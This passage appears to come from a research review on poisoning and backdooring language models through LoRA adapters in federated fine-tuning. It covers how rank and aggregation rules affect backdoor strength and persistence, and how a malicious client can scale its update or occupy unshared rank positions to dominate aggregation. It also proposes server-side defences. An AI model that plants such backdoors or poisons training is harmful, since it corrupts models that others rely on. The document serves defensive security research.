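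The theory also suggests why the two attacks respond differently to rank. A backdoor attacker wants the model to learn triggered examples without disturbing what it learns from clean ones, so the two sets of gradients should be nearly perpendicular. A label-flipping attacker does the most damage when the gradients from the wrong labels interfere with the clean ones. Two random directions in r dimensions overlap by about 1/√r, which is 1/2 at rank 4 and 1/16 at rank 256. A low rank therefore causes more interference, which hinders a backdoor and makes flipped labels more harmful.

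Experiments on BERT-large at ranks from 4 to 512 fit this account. Higher ranks made backdoors more effective and flipped labels less harmful. On film reviews, flipped labels did much more damage once the rank fell below 16. However, the low-rank runs used a learning rate ten times that of the high-rank runs, and the paper doesn't say at which rank it changed. A higher learning rate could make a model learn more wrong labels, so the effect of rank is hard to isolate.

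The starting variance of A affected backdoor attacks but hardly affected label-flipping attacks, although the theory predicts that it would. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because A changes during training, while the theory treats it as constant.

LoRA's advantage also depended on the trigger. When the trigger was a writing style, LoRA classified 85.5% of triggered inputs correctly and full fine-tuning 75.3%. When it was an instruction, the figures were 53.1% and 51.4%, so neither method offered much protection. The gap was also small for a chat model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, with 2% of its training data poisoned to make it answer harmful requests:

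| Backdoor method | Attack success, full fine-tuning | Attack success, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.9% | 84.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| VPI | 86.9% | 84.8% |

Some evidence suggests that rank also matters in federated training of language models. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that backdoors were noticeably harder to plant at rank 512 than at rank 1,024 or with full fine-tuning, especially in LLaMA-3.1-8B. But the attacker in that paper is the server, which has far more control than a client.

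Much of the work by Liang and colleagues doesn't apply to malicious clients, because they can write their own matrices. The experiments also include no aggregation and no clean training after the attack, so they can't show how long a backdoor lasts. The theory sets B to zero, so it fits FLoRA, where clients start each round with a new adapter, but it fits FedIT only in the first round.

The advice to keep the rank low is therefore risky if attackers can stay in training for hundreds of rounds. A low rank also does not rule out a simple backdoor, since linking one trigger direction to one harmful output needs only rank 1.

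### How servers combine different ranks

Clients with more memory can train higher ranks. Rank position j consists of column j of B and row j of A, and the complete update BA is the sum of the column-row products at all positions.

- HetLoRA, from *Heterogeneous LoRA for Federated Fine-tuning of On-Device Foundation Models*, uses zero-padding and truncation. The server sends a rank-8 client only the first eight positions. When the client returns them, the server fills its missing positions with zeros and averages A and B separately.
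- Contributor-only averaging leaves the padding out, so the server averages each position only over the clients that trained it. RBLA (rank-based LoRA aggregation) works this way, and so does *FediLoRA* (2025), which also weights clients by rank and amount of data.
- FlexLoRA sends each client as many of the strongest directions from its SVD as the client's rank allows.
- FLoRA stacks the adapters. Since stacks can contain blocks of any size, Wang and colleagues set no limit on a client's rank.

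*Towards Federated Low-Rank Adaptation of Language Models with Rank Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that padding doesn't change the product of a client's own matrices. The effect comes from averaging the zeros with other clients' matrices. The HetLoRA paper says that plain padding biases the model towards high-rank clients, while *FediLoRA* says that it dilutes their contributions. Both can be true, because only high-rank clients influence the last rank positions, but averaging in the zeros from lower-rank clients shrinks their contributions there.

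### One malicious client with a higher rank

Suppose nine honest clients have rank 8 and one malicious client has rank 16, all with equal weight. The malicious client puts a harmful update M in positions 9 to 16. These positions contain nothing from the honest clients, so no cross terms distort M. (This example and the calculations that follow come from the aggregation rules, not from attack experiments.)

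Averaging with zero-padding multiplies both the malicious columns of B and the malicious rows of A by 1/10, so their product is M/100. Stacking applies the client's weight only once, which gives M/10. Contributor-only averaging divides by one, because only one client trained those positions, so it leaves M unscaled.

| Rule | Strength of M | Factor by which the attacker must multiply both A and B for full strength |
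|---|---|---|
| Zero-padding, equal weights | 0.01 | 10 |
| Stacking | 0.1 | about 3.2 |
| Contributor-only averaging | 1 | 1 |

FlexLoRA's average also contains M/10 before compression. What remains afterwards depends on how strong M is compared with the honest updates.

Contributor-only averaging thus gives the malicious client as much control over positions 9 to 16 as it would have if it were the only client. One position is enough for a simple backdoor, so the extra rank is useful mainly because no other client trains those positions.

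Weighting by rank could add to this advantage. If *FediLoRA* makes a client's weight proportional to its rank, the malicious client in this example also gets 16/88, or 18%, of the weight in the first eight positions, compared with 10% under equal weights.

Positions with few contributors are common in published experiments. Wang and colleagues gave ten clients ranks from 64 down to 4: one client each at ranks 64 and 32, two each at 16 and 8, and four at 4. (Their list has an eleventh entry, apparently by mistake.) This is how strongly one client's own product would count at each position:

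| Positions | Clients that train them | Zero-padding | Contributor-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 10 | 1/100 | 1/100 |
| 5–8 | 6 | 1/100 | 1/36 |
| 9–16 | 4 | 1/100 | 1/16 |
| 17–32 | 2 | 1/100 | 1/4 |
| 33–64 | 1 | 1/100 | 1 |

Half of the 64 positions belong to a single client. Under stacking, every client's product would count for 1/10, whatever its rank.

### Whether honest clients can remove the poison

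With truncation, a rank-8 client never receives positions 9 to 16. It therefore trains on a model that doesn't contain a backdoor placed there, so it can't correct the backdoor or compensate for it elsewhere.

A high-rank attacker poses the most serious risk under contributor-only averaging, which averages each rank position over only the clients that train it. If the attacker has rank 16 and every other client has a lower rank, only the attacker changes the positions above the other clients' ranks. Once the attacker leaves, no client contributes to those positions, and a server would probably keep their old values. Any backdoor stored there would then stay for the rest of training.

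Zero-padding has the opposite effect. If the attacker leaves and all the other clients have rank 8, positions 9 to 16 contain only zeros and the poison disappears in one round. Suppose instead that three of the ten clients in each round are honest, have rank 16, and return the poisoned positions unchanged. In those positions, the averages of A and B each shrink to 0.3 of their previous size, so the poison falls to 0.09 of its previous strength each round. An attacker would have to keep sending the poison or attack in the last round before the server releases the model.

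Honest clients' contributions in those positions shrink just as fast, which may be one reason padding often performs poorly. In mixed-rank experiments by Wang and colleagues, Llama trained on one instruction dataset answered 7.97% of multiple-choice questions correctly with padding, compared with 29.54% with FLoRA. Each question had four options, so guessing would give about 25%.

Stacking avoids the problem of hidden positions. FLoRA merges the full sum of client updates into every client's W, so clients of any rank train with the poison in place, and their updates can counteract it if it conflicts with their data.

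In the parallel one-rank method from Zhang and colleagues, each client picks some of the positions at random, trains those and adds the rest to its frozen weights. Every honest client therefore uses the whole adapter, and different clients train each position over time. The server still averages each position only over the clients that trained it, and by chance that can be a single client.

Between 5 and 20 clients took part in each round of the experiments, and in one setting the average client trained 8 of the 16 positions. Suppose five clients take part, and one is malicious and trains all 16. The chance that none of the other four trains a given position is about (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, so the attacker would have sole control of about one position per weight matrix in each round. With 20 clients, the attacker would almost never have sole control of a position.

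### HetLoRA gives larger updates more weight

HetLoRA weights clients equally only in its simple version. In the full method, the server calculates the Frobenius norm of each client's product BA and weights the client in proportion to it. This is meant to give less weight to high-rank clients whose updates contain little information.

However, a large norm doesn't mean an update is useful, and the published description of the method doesn't include a limit on the norm. Suppose the nine honest clients all send the same update, with norm 1. The malicious client starts with an update of norm 1 that lies entirely in positions 9 to 16, then multiplies both of its factors by c. The update's norm becomes c², so its weight becomes c²/(9 + c²).

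| c | Malicious client's weight | Malicious product, equal weights | Malicious product, HetLoRA weights | Honest product, HetLoRA weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.09 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 74% | 0.25 | 13.5 | 0.07 |

Doubling both factors makes the malicious product 38 times stronger under HetLoRA's weights, compared with four times under equal weights. The attacker reaches full strength by scaling both factors by c ≈ 2.5, instead of the 10 needed under equal weights. Each increase in c also reduces the honest clients' weight, whereas under equal weights their product would stay at 0.81.

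The server could prevent most of this, without any new information, by scaling down any product more than twice as large as the median before calculating the weights. The malicious client could then get at most 18% of the weight, and its product would reach a strength of only about 0.07.

HetLoRA's rank pruning may also leave fewer and fewer honest clients updating the last positions alongside an attacker. During training, honest clients try to shrink their last few positions, and they permanently lower their rank if those positions turn out to be unnecessary. This reduces overfitting, but a malicious client can skip the pruning and keep its full rank.

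### FlexLoRA can make honest clients carry the poison

FlexLoRA's SVD also favours strong updates. With unequal ranks, the order of the directions determines which clients receive the poison.

Suppose all ten clients send the same eight honest directions, each with strength 1, and the malicious client adds a harmful direction with strength c. In the average, the honest directions have strength 1 and the harmful one has strength 0.1c. If c is below 10, the harmful direction is the ninth strongest. The server's rank-16 adapter contains it, but rank-8 clients don't receive it, so they don't send it back. If the attacker then stops, and no other client has a rank above 8, the direction disappears in the next round.

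If c is above 10, the harmful direction comes first. Each rank-8 client receives it in place of one honest direction, trains from it, and returns the harmful direction with its update. The honest clients then keep the backdoor in the global adapter, even if the attacker has left.

A factor of 10 should be easy to detect, but in practice honest directions vary in strength. If the weakest of the eight has strength 0.1, a harmful direction needs a strength just above 1 to replace it. That is no stronger than the main honest directions, so a norm threshold would probably miss it.

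Compression can also reduce performance for honest clients. The HetLoRA paper compared its method with averaging complete updates and compressing them by SVD. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, the smaller of two models scored 94.2 with HetLoRA and 63.3 with SVD. The paper attributes the difference to the cross terms, which it regards as useful information about how clients relate to each other rather than as noise.

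### Rank caps and minimum contributor counts

A server can limit the advantage a high rank gives an attacker by using a rank position only if enough clients have trained it. If at most f clients in a round are malicious, requiring f + 1 contributors guarantees that at least one is honest, and requiring 2f + 1 guarantees that most are.

If the server expects one attacker, each position needs three contributors for an honest majority. With the ranks that Wang and colleagues used, the server would discard positions 17 to 64. If it expects two attackers, each position needs five contributors, and only the first eight positions would remain. Much of the most capable clients' training would then be wasted.

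A gentler option is to keep every position but always divide by at least some minimum number. With a minimum of three, a lone contributor's average B and average A would each shrink to a third, so their product would be 1/9 as large. Honest high-rank clients would keep some influence, though their contributions would shrink in the same way.

Neither rule works if the attacker can add more clients. HetLoRA lets clients choose their own ranks, so a few sybils could all claim rank 64 and meet the minimum together. The server could instead assign the ranks itself, or choose at random which positions each client trains. In the parallel one-rank method, the client makes this random choice, so a malicious client could choose the same position every round. The server could prevent this by making the choice itself and ignoring uploads for any other position.

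Under stacking, a rank cap limits how complex a change a client can make in one round. Without a cap, a client could send a rank-4096 adapter for a 4096 × 4096 matrix, and the product of the adapter's factors could be any matrix. But FLoRA merges every round's update into W, so a client capped at rank 8 can still build a change of rank 80 over ten rounds. A cap also doesn't weaken a rank-1 backdoor, because a client's aggregation weight doesn't depend on its rank.

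The cap also limits how much one client can enlarge the stacks that every client has to download. Ten rank-16 adapters for one 4096 × 4096 matrix produce stacks with about 1.3 million numbers in total. If one of the ten clients sends a rank-2,048 adapter instead, the total grows to about 18 million.

Unequal ranks also complicate detection. Horus, the defence by Zhang and colleagues for clients with different image models, measures how much of A's strength lies in its five largest singular values. That share is 100% for any client with rank 5 or less, so an honest low-rank client could look unusual. Norms and cosines of the product BA avoid this problem because BA has the same shape at every rank.

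### Testing attacks on mixed-rank systems

Published attacks on mixed-rank LoRA systems are hard to find. Dong and colleagues' GAP attack targets FedIT, which needs equal ranks unless the server adds padding. Vuillod and colleagues gave all clients the same rank in each run. So there is experimental evidence that rank affects how quickly a backdoor takes hold and how long it lasts, but the risks from unequal ranks have only been inferred.

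An experiment could test whether an attacker benefits from using a rank position that no other client trains. The attacker would send the same harmful rank-1 update in two runs, first in a position that every client trains and then in one that only the attacker trains. Under contributor-only averaging, the backdoor should be much stronger in the second run. The attacker would then leave, and researchers would count how many rounds the backdoor lasted. Zero-padding should quickly remove it from the unshared position, while contributor-only averaging should preserve it.

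The experiment would also have to confirm that honest training works under each rule. In one mixed-rank test by Zhang and colleagues, who proposed parallel one-rank adaptation, FLoRA scored 33.82 on a set of written instructions in all three runs, the same as the untuned model. This suggests that its updates didn't affect the model's answers. A backdoor would probably fail in such a system too, so FLoRA would seem secure only because the model hadn't learned anything.
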